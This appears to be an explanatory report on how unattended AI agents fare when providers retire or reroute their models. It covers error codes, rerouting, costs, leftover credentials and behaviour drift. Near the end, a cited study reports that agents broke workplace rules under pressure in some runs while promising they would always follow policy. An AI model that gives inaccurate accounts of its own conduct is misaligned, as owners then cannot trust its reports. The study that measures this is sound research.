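Even a published date can change. Google's plans for Gemini 2.5 Flash changed three times:

| When | What Google planned for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Retirement in June 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Retirement on 16 October 2026 |
| September 2026 | Service "until further notice" |
| November 2026 | Rerouting from 1 December 2026 |

Google Cloud listed the first retirement date, 17 June 2026, exactly a year after the model's release. In December 2025, *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of Google's deprecations page for the Gemini API, gave June 2026 as the earliest possible date.

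In spring 2026 Google announced on Google Cloud that it had moved the retirement of the Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October. By June the Gemini API had the same date. In September Google dropped the date from the Gemini API and said the models were not deprecated.

That lasted about six weeks. On 2 November Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash and said it would redirect the model's requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that it redirects those requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The smallest of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was still available in December.

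The owner of an agent that started on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1 January 2026 would have expected it to last 167 days. After the spring announcement, that estimate rose to 288 days. In September there was no retirement date, so the owner could not have calculated an estimate. The agent ended up with 334 days, twice the original estimate, before a different model replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some users briefly lost access to the 2.5 models well before Google's listed shutdown dates. In July 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash began to fail with a message that the model was no longer available. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several developers reported that their products were offline. The model then came back, and one user guessed that Google had disabled the wrong one. An agent that gives up permanently after such an error would have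 stopped three months before the listed date.

Google had closed the 2.5 models to new customers. Another thread, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, describes a new project that could not use Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, even though the model's listed shutdown date was still 16 October. An agent on a new account therefore had no time left, while existing agents kept running. An owner who moved a working agent to a new account could have cut it off by accident.

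The dates also differed between Google's two platforms. A user asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why that model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on Google Cloud. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a Google Cloud customer described a notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October. An owner who checks the wrong platform's list could easily get the agent's end date wrong by months.

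Google also postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first shutdown date it listed on Google Cloud was 5 February 2026, again one year after release. A user in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* was later given 31 March, and Google shut the model down on 1 June. An agent that started on launch day therefore had 481 days instead of 365.

Both models outlasted their first published shutdown dates. Gemini 3.7 Flash launched in August with no shutdown date (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) and lasted only 56 days.

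## What does a program receive after its model is retired?

When Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, agents that used it kept getting answers, because Google passed their requests to a newer model. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 got errors once Anthropic retired it on 30 November. On Microsoft's platform either can happen, depending on a setting the owner chose.

For an agent that nobody is watching, the response it receives after its model is retired matters more than the notice period. Automatic routing to another model can keep the agent running long after its owner has forgotten about it. An error leaves the agent without a model unless its scaffold has another one to try.

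### Errors

A server's reply to a web request carries a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, codes in the 400s mean the server rejected it, and codes in the 500s mean something went wrong on the server. Providers return at least three codes in the 400s for requests to retired models.

On Anthropic's API, a request for a retired model returns a 404 error of the type `not_found_error`. A 404 means only that the server found nothing under that name, so a program can't tell from the code alone whether the provider retired the model or the developer mistyped its ID. Microsoft returns the more informative 410 Gone, which by convention means that the thing requested used to exist and isn't coming back.

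Google Cloud typically returns a 404 error for a retired Gemini model, but not for every retired model it hosted. According to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, requests for xAI's Grok 4.1 would return a 400 error after the platform stopped serving it on 20 August 2026. A 400 normally means the request was badly formed, so a developer might first look for a mistake in their own code.

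OpenAI says on its deprecations page that a model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API" after its shutdown date, but it doesn't specify an error code. AWS says that requests to a retired Bedrock model will fail and that "migration will not happen automatically."

The agent that calls `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` would therefore start getting 404 errors when Anthropic retires the model on 22 January 2027. Switching to the undated name `claude-opus-4-5` wouldn't help, because Anthropic is retiring both names together. What the agent did next would depend on its scaffold.

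Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* says customers pay only for requests that return a 200 code, so failed requests are free. An agent could keep sending requests to a retired model for months without adding to the model bill, although its owner would still pay for the machine it runs on. The finance department might notice a sudden rise in spending, but a fall to zero looks the same as when the agent is idle.

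### Google's move to automatic routing

At the start of June 2026, Google's policy for the Gemini API was that a shut-down model was "completely turned off." Google turned off Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite on 1 June, but it had made an exception for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March.

From October, Google usually used automatic routing when it withdrew text models from the Gemini API. The table's March and October entries come from Google's own release notes, and the December entries come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

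| Model requested | Rerouted from | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 December 2026 (due) | Gemini 4 Carbon |

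Google still switches some products off, so an owner can't assume that it will reroute everything it withdraws. On the day it began rerouting the two Flash models, it announced that an older version of its Deep Research agent would shut down on 23 October, and told users to change the name in their requests themselves. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, lists a 22 October shutdown for three preview versions of the Veo 3.1 video model.

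A program may receive answers from a model its owner did not expect. In June, Google recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to replace 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to replace 2.5 Flash. By December it had chosen different successors for both. An owner who tested the June recommendations but left the old model ID in place, relying on Google to make the switch, would have ended up with a model they had never tried. A rerouted request can also fail if the newer model rejects one of its settings.

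Google's notices give a start date for each reroute but no end date. Google will presumably withdraw Gemini 3.6 Flash too, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` might then go to another model or start to fail, so an agent that survived one retirement through a reroute may not survive the next.

### What a rerouted agent costs

Google has said it charges the successor's rate for the reroutes since November. That rate isn't necessarily higher. For instance, Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash at a lower price than 3.5 Flash.

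The bill can also rise when the price per token stays the same. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. But according to Releasebot's copy of the notice, Carbon can use more "thinking" tokens, which a model generates while reasoning before it answers. Google charges for these as output. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 8 cents on either model. If Carbon used 4,000 output tokens for the same request, the cost would be 12 cents.

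A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, describes a much larger jump. The customer's program made about 47,800 short calls through the alias `gemini-flash-latest` in July 2026, and the customer expected each to return about 50 tokens. The customer blamed the alias's move to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which thinks by default and added hundreds or thousands of tokens to each call. At $7.50 per million output tokens, a 50-token answer costs $0.000375, and a thousand thinking tokens add $0.0075, or 20 times as much.

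The customer also blamed a roughly fivefold rise in token prices, which is hard to reconcile with Google's release notes. The alias had pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash since May, and that model cost more than 3.6 Flash. Perhaps the customer was comparing the new price with an older model's. This was an alias update, not a retirement, but an agent could run into the same problem if Google reroutes it to a model that uses more thinking tokens.

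If the agent runs on prepaid credit, a higher bill can eventually stop it. In September, Tech Dev Notes reported that Google had documented a 402 Payment Required error for accounts with no credit left. Google advises developers to add credit or turn on automatic top-ups, and not to retry the request. A rerouted agent could still have a working model but stop a few weeks later because nobody had topped up the account.

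### Microsoft's upgrade setting

A customer of Microsoft's Foundry platform creates a deployment, which is a named connection to a particular version of a model. The customer's program sends requests to that name, so Microsoft can change the model behind it without any change to the program.

For standard deployments, the `versionUpgradeOption` setting controls when Microsoft upgrades the model version. With `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`, Microsoft upgrades the deployment when it chooses a new default version, which may be well before the old one retires. With `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, it upgrades the deployment when the old version retires. With `NoAutoUpgrade`, it never upgrades the deployment, which stops working when the model retires.

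Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 hadn't been available as a regional standard deployment until then, and Microsoft added it in the eight regions that had offered the old versions, seven in the United States and one in Sweden. It left the November 2024 version in place because it wasn't due to retire until October.

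An agent on the August 2024 version would have moved to GPT-5.1 if its deployment used `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, and would have stopped getting answers if it used `NoAutoUpgrade`. An owner might well choose `NoAutoUpgrade` to keep an agent's behaviour stable, which is sensible while somebody is looking after the agent. If they stop, the agent loses its model on a fixed date.

Microsoft doesn't automatically upgrade provisioned deployments, for which customers pay to reserve computing capacity, so their owners have to initiate the move. The replacement model becomes available in the relevant regions about 30 days before retirement. The owner can then have Microsoft shift the traffic over 20 to 30 minutes, or set up a second deployment and switch to it after testing. Batch deployments, which process large jobs in the background, also need someone to move them.

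This means an agent with reserved capacity is more likely to lose its model through neglect than one on a standard deployment. But reserved capacity is a continuing expense, so somebody is more likely to remember what it is for.

Microsoft moves deployments of preview models to a newer preview or to the finished model, and their owners can't choose to stay on the old version. In the rare cases where no replacement exists, requests return 410 Gone.

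Automatic upgrades could keep an agent supplied with a model for a long time. On Microsoft's usual schedule, an agent that started on a new model and stayed on `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` would change models about every 18 months. Nobody would have to edit its code, as long as Microsoft kept offering suitable replacements and the agent could work with them.

### Losing access before the retirement date

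Some agents lose access to a model while other customers are still using it. This can happen under AWS's 15-day inactivity rule, which applies to Bedrock models in their notice (Legacy) period.

Suppose AWS puts a model into its Legacy period on 10 March and sets an end date of 10 September. An agent that runs every day should keep its access until September. An agent that runs on the first of each month last used the model on 1 March, so by 1 April it has been inactive for 31 days. If AWS has cut off its access, the April run fails 162 days before the published end date.

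AWS says only that customers "may" lose access, so the April run might still succeed. But the rule most affects agents that run rarely, which are also easy to forget. It doesn't affect an agent that runs at least once a fortnight.

Customers discovered Google's restriction on new users of the Gemini 2.5 models before Google announced it. In July 2026, the thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* asked whether "new" referred to the age of the API key, the project's history or something else. It also mentioned a paying customer who had lost access to an old account and couldn't use the model from the new one. Google didn't add the restriction to its release notes until 18 September.

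Microsoft defines an existing customer more precisely, as a subscription that has already deployed the exact model version. Once a model is deprecated, only those subscriptions can create new deployments of it. A new subscription doesn't qualify, even if it belongs to the same organisation, so an agent moved to one can lose access to its model.

### Why one model has several end dates

The company that runs the model sets its end date, and that isn't always the company that developed it.

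A platform's name can mislead people about who runs the model. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS operates Bedrock. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has retired on Claude Platform on AWS but not on Bedrock, largely because AWS's policy requires longer notice. Google Cloud also has two versions of its Claude service, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and their retirement dates can differ.

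Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from standard deployments on its hosting platform on 31 March 2026. OpenAI will keep that version on its own API for another 289 days, until 14 January 2027. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, while OpenAI decides later.

Even Google's two platforms often disagree about Google's own models. The Gemini API and Google Cloud both withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, but other models lasted longer on Google Cloud:

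| Model | Left the Gemini API | Left Google Cloud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preview (September 2025) | 31 March 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 100 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 25 May 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 45 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview | 25 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 22 days |

The Google Cloud dates are when Google Cloud announced that the models were gone. On 16 November, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, Google Cloud still listed both as available with a new discounted service. Two agents with the same model ID could therefore have been getting answers from different models, depending on which Google platform they used.

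### Paying to keep a retired model

On Bedrock, a customer can keep using a retired model through a private arrangement with the model's developer. Somebody has to ask for this, as with OpenAI's dedicated capacity.

In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer who runs a family wellness app asked about Google Cloud's Extended Lifecycle Access. The app's data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, the European Union or on Google's global service. The customer didn't know whether the old model would remain available in Canada during the extended period. They were also unsure when that period began, because the email gave 20 October and the documentation gave 16 October.

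Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November, about three weeks after the later of those dates. A customer waiting for it there had good reason to want the old model for a little longer.

### Outcomes by provider and setting

| Provider or platform | Setting or situation | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated or undated ID of a retired model | 404 `not_found_error` |
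| OpenAI | Standard API | Request refused |
| OpenAI | Dedicated capacity arranged with OpenAI | Answers from the old model |
| Amazon Bedrock | Model past its end date | Request fails |
| Amazon Bedrock | Private arrangement with the model's developer | Answers from the old model |
| Amazon Bedrock | Model in its Legacy period, unused for 15 days | Access may end early |
| Google Cloud | Retired Gemini model | Usually a 404 error |
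| Gemini API | Model shut down, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash | Request fails |
| Gemini API | Model rerouted, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers from a newer model |
| Microsoft | `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` | Answers from a newer model, possibly before retirement |
| Microsoft | `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` | Answers from a newer model once the old one retires |
| Microsoft | `NoAutoUpgrade` | 410 Gone |
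| Microsoft | Reserved capacity that nobody has moved | 410 Gone |
| Microsoft | Preview model | Answers from a newer model, or 410 Gone if there is no replacement |

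## Would an unsupervised agent end silently when its model stops answering?

Suppose the agent on Claude Opus 4.5 gets its first 404 error on 22 January 2027 and its scaffold has no fallback list. The agent can't work out what went wrong, even if the error message says in plain English that the model is gone, because the model was the only part of the agent that could understand English.

When the model stops answering, the agent's response depends on ordinary code that somebody wrote months earlier. Most likely the agent makes no more decisions, and quite possibly nobody notices. Its server, accounts and passwords stay as they were.

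### What the leftover code does

The simplest scaffold doesn't handle the error, so it crashes and stays off until someone starts it again. Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they crash. In that case the scaffold starts up, loads the agent's memory, sends a request, gets the same 404 and crashes again. With a restart every five minutes, it crashes 288 times a day. Some supervisors stop restarting it after a few attempts.

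Other scaffolds catch the error and retry, usually waiting longer each time. Six retries with waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds take about a minute, which is long enough for a brief overload to pass but doesn't help if the model has been retired. More careful code checks the status code first. It retries after a 503 (service unavailable) or a 429 (too many requests), but gives up at once after a 404, which usually means the request itself is wrong.

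Whether an agent keeps retrying hardly matters once its model has retired, since it gets no answer either way. But if the model disappears only briefly, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in July 2026, an agent that keeps retrying recovers without help.

Agents that run on a timer can keep failing long after their model stops answering. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built with OpenClaw, a free scaffold that connects a model to memory files, tools, a scheduler and messaging apps. The agents ran around the clock on rented virtual machines, and two of them used Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" prompts the agent to go through a checklist, by default every 30 minutes. If Anthropic retired the model behind such an agent, the timer would still go off 48 times a day. After 90 days the scaffold would have sent 4,320 requests, all of which returned errors.

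The failure is hardest to notice when code catches the error and continues without reporting it. A script that summarises a mailbox every night might save an empty summary and exit normally, so the server's records would show a successful run.

A retirement can also interrupt a task halfway. Suppose an agent pays an invoice in one step and records the payment in the next. If the provider retires the model between the two steps, the money has gone but the accounts still list the invoice as unpaid. If somebody later gives the agent a new model, it could pay the invoice again.

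### Pipelines that stopped

Developers have reported several breakages of this kind. In June 2026, a paying Gemini customer posted about a program that turned scanned documents into questions and answers, one page at a time (Rinkesh (2026), in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*). Its main model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had begun returning errors within the previous two days. The program had fallback models, but Google had shut down two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, on 1 June.

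The log shows that on 18 June the program tried 2.0 Flash-Lite and got a 404, then got another from 2.0 Flash less than two seconds later. Both backups had been useless for 17 days, but the program had not needed them in that time, so no error had revealed the problem. The next morning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered but cut its output short, and the program moved on to the next model.

Rinkesh asked on Google's forum for a stable model to build on, and a reply recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash. Less than four months later, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a different model.

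Many companies build agents on automation platforms, where they choose the model from a menu. These platforms' notices describe much the same outcome. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail whenever they ran after that date, and told customers to replace the model themselves. Snowflake, a data company, said in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that requests for Opus 4, including those from agents, would start to fail on 1 May. Agents using Opus 4 on Snowflake therefore lost the model 45 days before Anthropic retired it.

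Switching an agent to a new model can take some work even when someone is there to do it. UiPath's *Community LLM Models Deprecation* gave users of its Community agents until 31 August 2026 to open each agent, pick a new model from a list and publish the agent again. Users with several copies of an agent had to repeat this for each one.

All of this evidence comes from people who were paying attention or from companies warning their customers. No published study seems to have followed an unattended agent past its model's retirement date. The Arrakis figures on dormant agents come closest, but inactivity alone doesn't show whether an agent has lost its model or nobody has triggered it.

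### Does the agent have any warning?

An agent can end "silently" in the sense that it did not predict its end, that nobody told its owner, or that outsiders couldn't see it stop. An agent might write a long farewell and still stop without its owner noticing.

An agent can't learn anything after its model is retired, so any warning has to reach it while the model still works. The best evidence on this comes from the AI Village, a public experiment that the organisation AI Digest has run since April 2025. More than 15 agents, nearly all on different models, share a group chat and work on goals such as organising a park clean-up. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that a server drives each agent's loop and that the organisers usually send the agents only a few messages a week. Agents rarely leave, but sometimes one does because a company has shut down its model.

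The agent Claude 3.7 Sonnet left on 19 February 2026, the day Anthropic retired the model it ran on. It clearly had warning. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists its last working sessions, in which it wrote a farewell letter and several times checked the handover documents it had written for other agents. It also made a template for future agents' retirements. Its saved memory, written on 18 February, already described the retirement in the past tense.

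According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, other agents joined in and spent the end of 17 February writing farewell messages, and one needed six attempts to save its message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 joined the next day, while the departing agent was still finishing its work. Much of this account comes from Claude-written summaries that AI Digest warns may contain mistakes, but the session list and saved memory support the main points.

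Gemini 3 Pro's departure on 9 March looks very different. In AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the agent's last saved memory is from the afternoon of Friday 6 March. It lists the agent's status as "ACTIVE" and includes a reminder to watch another agent closely the following week, after a game in which some agents had secretly played saboteurs. Nothing in the published part of the memory mentions a shutdown. The agent didn't work over the weekend and was gone by Monday.

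Anthropic gave much longer notice of its model's retirement than Google did, which may partly explain the difference. But long notice helps an agent only if someone tells it about the retirement or the agent looks it up.

Gemini 3 Pro is also an imperfect example of a model's withdrawal ending an agent. Google rerouted requests for the old model to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the agent could probably have kept running. Instead, AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* records that a separate agent with the new model joined the Village on 9 March, and the organisers seem to have ended the old agent themselves.

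Most other departures are even weaker evidence about retirement. Claude Opus 4 left in September 2025 (AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*), nine months before Anthropic retired its model. In the Village's first two months, AI Digest mostly swapped older agents for newer ones. GPT-4o, for example, left on the day GPT-4.1 arrived.

An agent can be warned that its model may be withdrawn and wrongly dismiss the warning. In November 2026 a person in contact with the Village passed on a message suggesting that Google might really be withdrawing Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent on that model wrote a farewell, then a grateful message when it concluded that the news was false (AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*). "I had made peace with my own erasure," it wrote. Its first belief was closer to the truth, because Google had already deprecated the model and was about to reroute its requests.

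These agents had a group chat, internet access and people who followed their work. An agent that only sorts invoices is unlikely to come across news about its own model unless a notice arrives in a mailbox it reads.

### Does anyone tell the owner?

Companies that host agents usually try to warn the agents' owners. Under DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* (2026), customers get an email and a dashboard notice 14 days before a model is withdrawn, and another email a week later. After the withdrawal, requests to the model return a 404 error.

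Airia, which sells software for managing AI agents, warns users more insistently, with a banner across the top of its app that they can't dismiss in the last 15 days before a model is retired. Airia's *Model deprecation* says that the banner stays until someone has replaced the model in every affected agent, even after the model has gone. That should work well on anyone who logs in, but an owner who has forgotten the agent may never open the app.

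Some organisations leave users to check for deprecated models themselves. The University of Texas at Dallas offers its staff and students several models through a service called CometAI. It publishes a *CometAI Deprecated Model List* and asks them to check it from time to time and update their own agents.

Once the agent has stopped, its owner may have to notice that something is missing, which can be difficult. In OpenClaw, if the heartbeat checklist turns up nothing that needs attention, the agent replies `HEARTBEAT_OK` and the software hides the reply. Unless the software reports failed requests some other way, the owner hears nothing whether the agent has lost its model or is healthy with nothing to do.

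The same study gives some idea of how much agents depend on people noticing failures. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an update on 10 February 2026 fixed them. Before then, Shapira and colleagues write, a person would spot the failure and restart the task, or message the agent to check its email. Twenty researchers used these agents over two weeks, so someone was usually around, and without them the failed tasks would not have run.

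An owner who expects a report every morning is much more likely to notice that the agent has stopped, because a missing report is easy to spot and doesn't require a working model. Forgotten agents don't have this advantage, because nobody expects to hear from them.

By definition, an unsupervised agent's owner doesn't learn of the failure when it happens, no matter how many emails, banners and log entries it produces. The owner may find out much later, for example when someone asks for work the agent was supposed to have done.

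### Can outsiders see it stop?

From outside, an agent that has lost its model looks much like an idle one. Claude Opus 4.5, a Village agent running on the model that Anthropic will retire in January, once posted nothing for 21 hours, then joked that it had been building a "monument" (AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*). Another agent's log for 20 November 2026 contains several sessions labelled "silent standby", in which the agent waited for other agents to give it work (AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*). Anthropic retired that agent's model ten days later, but the retirement did not cause the silence on 20 November.

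Public posts are a poor guide for the same reason. In November 2025 the agents started blogs at the request of the Village's organisers. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025) found that their posting soon became patchy, although the agents were still running. A reader who saw only the blogs could easily have thought that some agents had shut down.

The Village agents faced this problem in November 2026, when their goal was to take a census of the world's AI agents. They counted an agent as active only if it had taken at least one public action dated 1 November or later. They also left out programs that only followed a schedule, and wanted evidence that an AI model was behind the activity. These rules are sensible, but an agent that posted on 2 November and lost its model on 3 November would still count as active.

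An outsider could also mistake a stopped agent for a running one, because an agent can write a script that acts later without calling its model. During a week of coding challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used background scripts that submitted its entries in the minute each challenge opened (AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*). If an agent left a script like that running every day, its account would look active long after its last decision. To catch the mistake, an outsider would have to notice that the activity never responded to anything new.

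Old software sometimes contains clues to when it could last have worked. The Hacker News (2025) reported that security researchers had dated a malicious program partly by the discontinued OpenAI interface it called, although they found no evidence that anyone had ever used the program.

The Village is unusually open because AI Digest publishes the date each agent leaves. For most agents, only the owner and the provider have records that could show whether the agent ended when its model stopped answering, and the provider sees only that an account's requests are failing or have stopped.

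### What stays behind

The table shows what each part on the agent's side does after the retirement if nobody intervenes.

| What remains | What it does without the model | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Keeps running and costing money | An unpaid bill, or someone turning it off |
| Scheduled job that calls the model | Starts on time and fails | Someone deleting the job |
| Scheduled job that runs ordinary code | Works as before | Someone deleting the job, or a change in something it relies on |
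| Passwords and access keys | Still open the same systems | Expiry, or someone cancelling them |
| Email and other accounts | Stay open and receive messages | The service closing them |
| Subscriptions and payments already set up | Go through on their dates | Cancellation, or a payment that fails |
| Sub-agents on other models | Carry on with the work they have | Finishing the task, or losing their own model |

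Agents can collect a lot of access that doesn't depend on their model. In the Village, each agent gets its own Linux computer, a Google account and a GitHub account. The agents also share a token for Cloudflare, a web hosting company, which they use to publish websites with databases. Binksmith adds that some agents have used their Google accounts to join Twitter, the newsletter site Substack and Printful, which prints and ships goods to order.

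Village agents also ran online shops in the summer of 2025, competing to make the most profit from merchandise. A shop that uses a service to print and ship each order can keep taking customers' money after the agent that opened it has stopped. But if a customer emails to complain about a missing parcel, no one will read the message.

Leftover credentials are probably the bigger danger, since some never expire. An attacker who breaks into the server of an agent that stopped a year ago can still use them. The agent's owner is also less likely to notice the break-in, because there is no normal activity for it to disrupt.

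Some access will lapse anyway, because services close unused accounts, cards expire, and companies suspend accounts for other reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes record that its GitHub account was unusable while its model still worked normally. An agent's access can therefore end before its model stops answering, or years afterwards.

Sub-agents are separate agents that a main agent starts to handle part of a job. Suppose a main agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 has given a research task to a sub-agent running on Claude Fable 5.2. When the main agent loses its model on 22 January, the sub-agent can still finish its research and send back a report. The work then stops because nothing reads the report or assigns the next task. But if the sub-agent has its own timer and standing instructions, it could keep going until its own model retires, which Anthropic says won't happen before November 2027.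 Whether the whole system ends in January depends on how much decision-making the main agent had delegated.

Few agents seem to set up such arrangements for themselves. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use heartbeats and scheduled tasks to make progress alone, but the agents rarely did so unless the owner told them to, and asked for detailed instructions instead. That was in February 2026, and newer models may well behave differently. In older agents, at least, a person probably asked for most of the jobs left on the schedule.

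The files an agent leaves behind can outlast it by years but may go unused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's collection of lessons was still online after it left. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* observes that Village agents write exhaustive records and guides for newcomers, but don't go back to them and end up relearning the same lessons.

The memory files may be more useful to someone who wants to restart the agent. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, instructions and long-term memory in ordinary text files, and gives the instructions to whichever model is in use. An agent that stopped in January could still have those files in June, along with its passwords and task list. Anyone who controls the server could then put a working model's ID in the settings and restart it.

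## If a newer model answers instead, does the same agent carry on?

A restart like that takes a person, but automatic routing can move an agent to a newer model without anyone deciding that it should run there. This happened on 1 December 2026 to agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent's memory, passwords and task list are unchanged, but a different model now determines how they are used. The agent may not work at all, because its old requests may no longer suit the new model.

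### Settings the newer model rejects

A request contains settings as well as text, and newer models don't accept all the old ones. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five that cause a 400 error on Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5:

- `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which control how random the model's choice of words is
- a fixed budget of tokens for thinking
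- the old way of turning thinking off
- an instruction that forces the model to call a tool
- a "prefill", where the developer writes the first words of the model's reply

Sonnet 4.5 accepted all of these. Anthropic doesn't reroute requests, so the errors appear when an owner changes only the model ID, or when a fallback list sends the old settings to a newer Claude model. If an agent uses an older version of Anthropic's API, Anthropic rejects the three randomness settings only on Claude 4.7 and later models, and only if the developer changed them from their defaults.

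The same request can also succeed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that OpenRouter silently ignores the three randomness settings.

Google is more lenient than Anthropic about some settings. The table compares Sonnet 5.5 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which now answers requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini column is based on Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* and its general migration guide.

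| Setting in the old request | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| `temperature`, `top_p`, `top_k` | 400 error | Ignored |
| Fixed budget of thinking tokens | 400 error | Deprecated |
| Prefilled reply | 400 error | Not supported |

Google returns a 400 error when a request to a Gemini 4 model includes a thinking budget. An agent that still sends one might keep working after a reroute to a Gemini 3 model, then fail when the next reroute sends it to a Gemini 4 model.

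### A rerouted request that fails

Gemini 3 models also have stricter requirements for tool calls. When a model calls a tool, its reply includes a "thought signature", an encrypted record of its reasoning, which the scaffold has to send back with the tool's result. If a required signature is missing, Google returns an error instead of the warning it gave with older models.

Google's *Thought signatures* uses the example of an agent that has to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is late. Suppose a developer wrote the scaffold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it saves only the name and arguments of each tool call:

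1. The scaffold sends the task to `gemini-2.5-flash`. Google routes it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which replies with a call to the flight-checking tool and a signature.
2. The scaffold runs the tool, which returns "delayed".
3. The scaffold sends the history back without the signature. Google returns a 400 error, and the agent never books the taxi.

This agent would fail at the second request of every task that needs a tool. If the owner sent it a test message that needed no tools, it would answer normally.

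A user got this error while trying Gemini 3 Pro Preview with an AI helper on Discourse, a platform for online forums. The error message in the thread *Google gemini-3-api helper API response error* refers to a search call with no signature.

Some mismatches are harder to spot because Google returns no error. Google warns that Gemini 3 models usually return an empty response and stop if a tool's result doesn't have the same name and ID as the call. Because the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends, and the scaffold could easily record the task as finished.

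Claude models can cause similar failures. Sonnet 5.5 thinks by default, so its response can begin with a thinking block. A scaffold that expects text in the first block then breaks, even though the request succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if the scaffold edits the agent's standing instructions and then sends back thinking from a later turn. An agent that keeps its memory in those instructions and updates it while working could hit this error often.

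Some programs also had trouble when Google renamed tools in the September 2026 version of its Antigravity agent, changing `write_file` to `write_to_file` and `list_files` to `list_dir`. Programs that ran the tools on their own machines needed new code, but those that only read the agent's final answer needed just the new agent name.

### How much does behaviour change?

An agent may act differently on a newer model even if all its requests succeed. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarises Microsoft's warning that a new model can leave out data fields or call tools in a different order without raising the error rate.

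In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping an agent's files fixed and changing only the model. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, a rule-following office assistant, and the same memory of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. In each of 96 workplace scenarios, the model had to choose whether to follow a rule, and then got a message challenging its choice. With repeats and variations, the experiment took 5,760 runs.

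Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. An agent moved from Gemma to GLM would break the rules about twice as often, in 6.2% of cases instead of 2.9%. Moving between GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference, and neither did running the same model twice.

Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle pressure to break a policy. Every model promised to follow the policy in every run, so an owner who asked the agent would not have learned that anything had changed. The researchers also told the models that their "backend infrastructure" had changed but their identity had not, and this had no clear effect.

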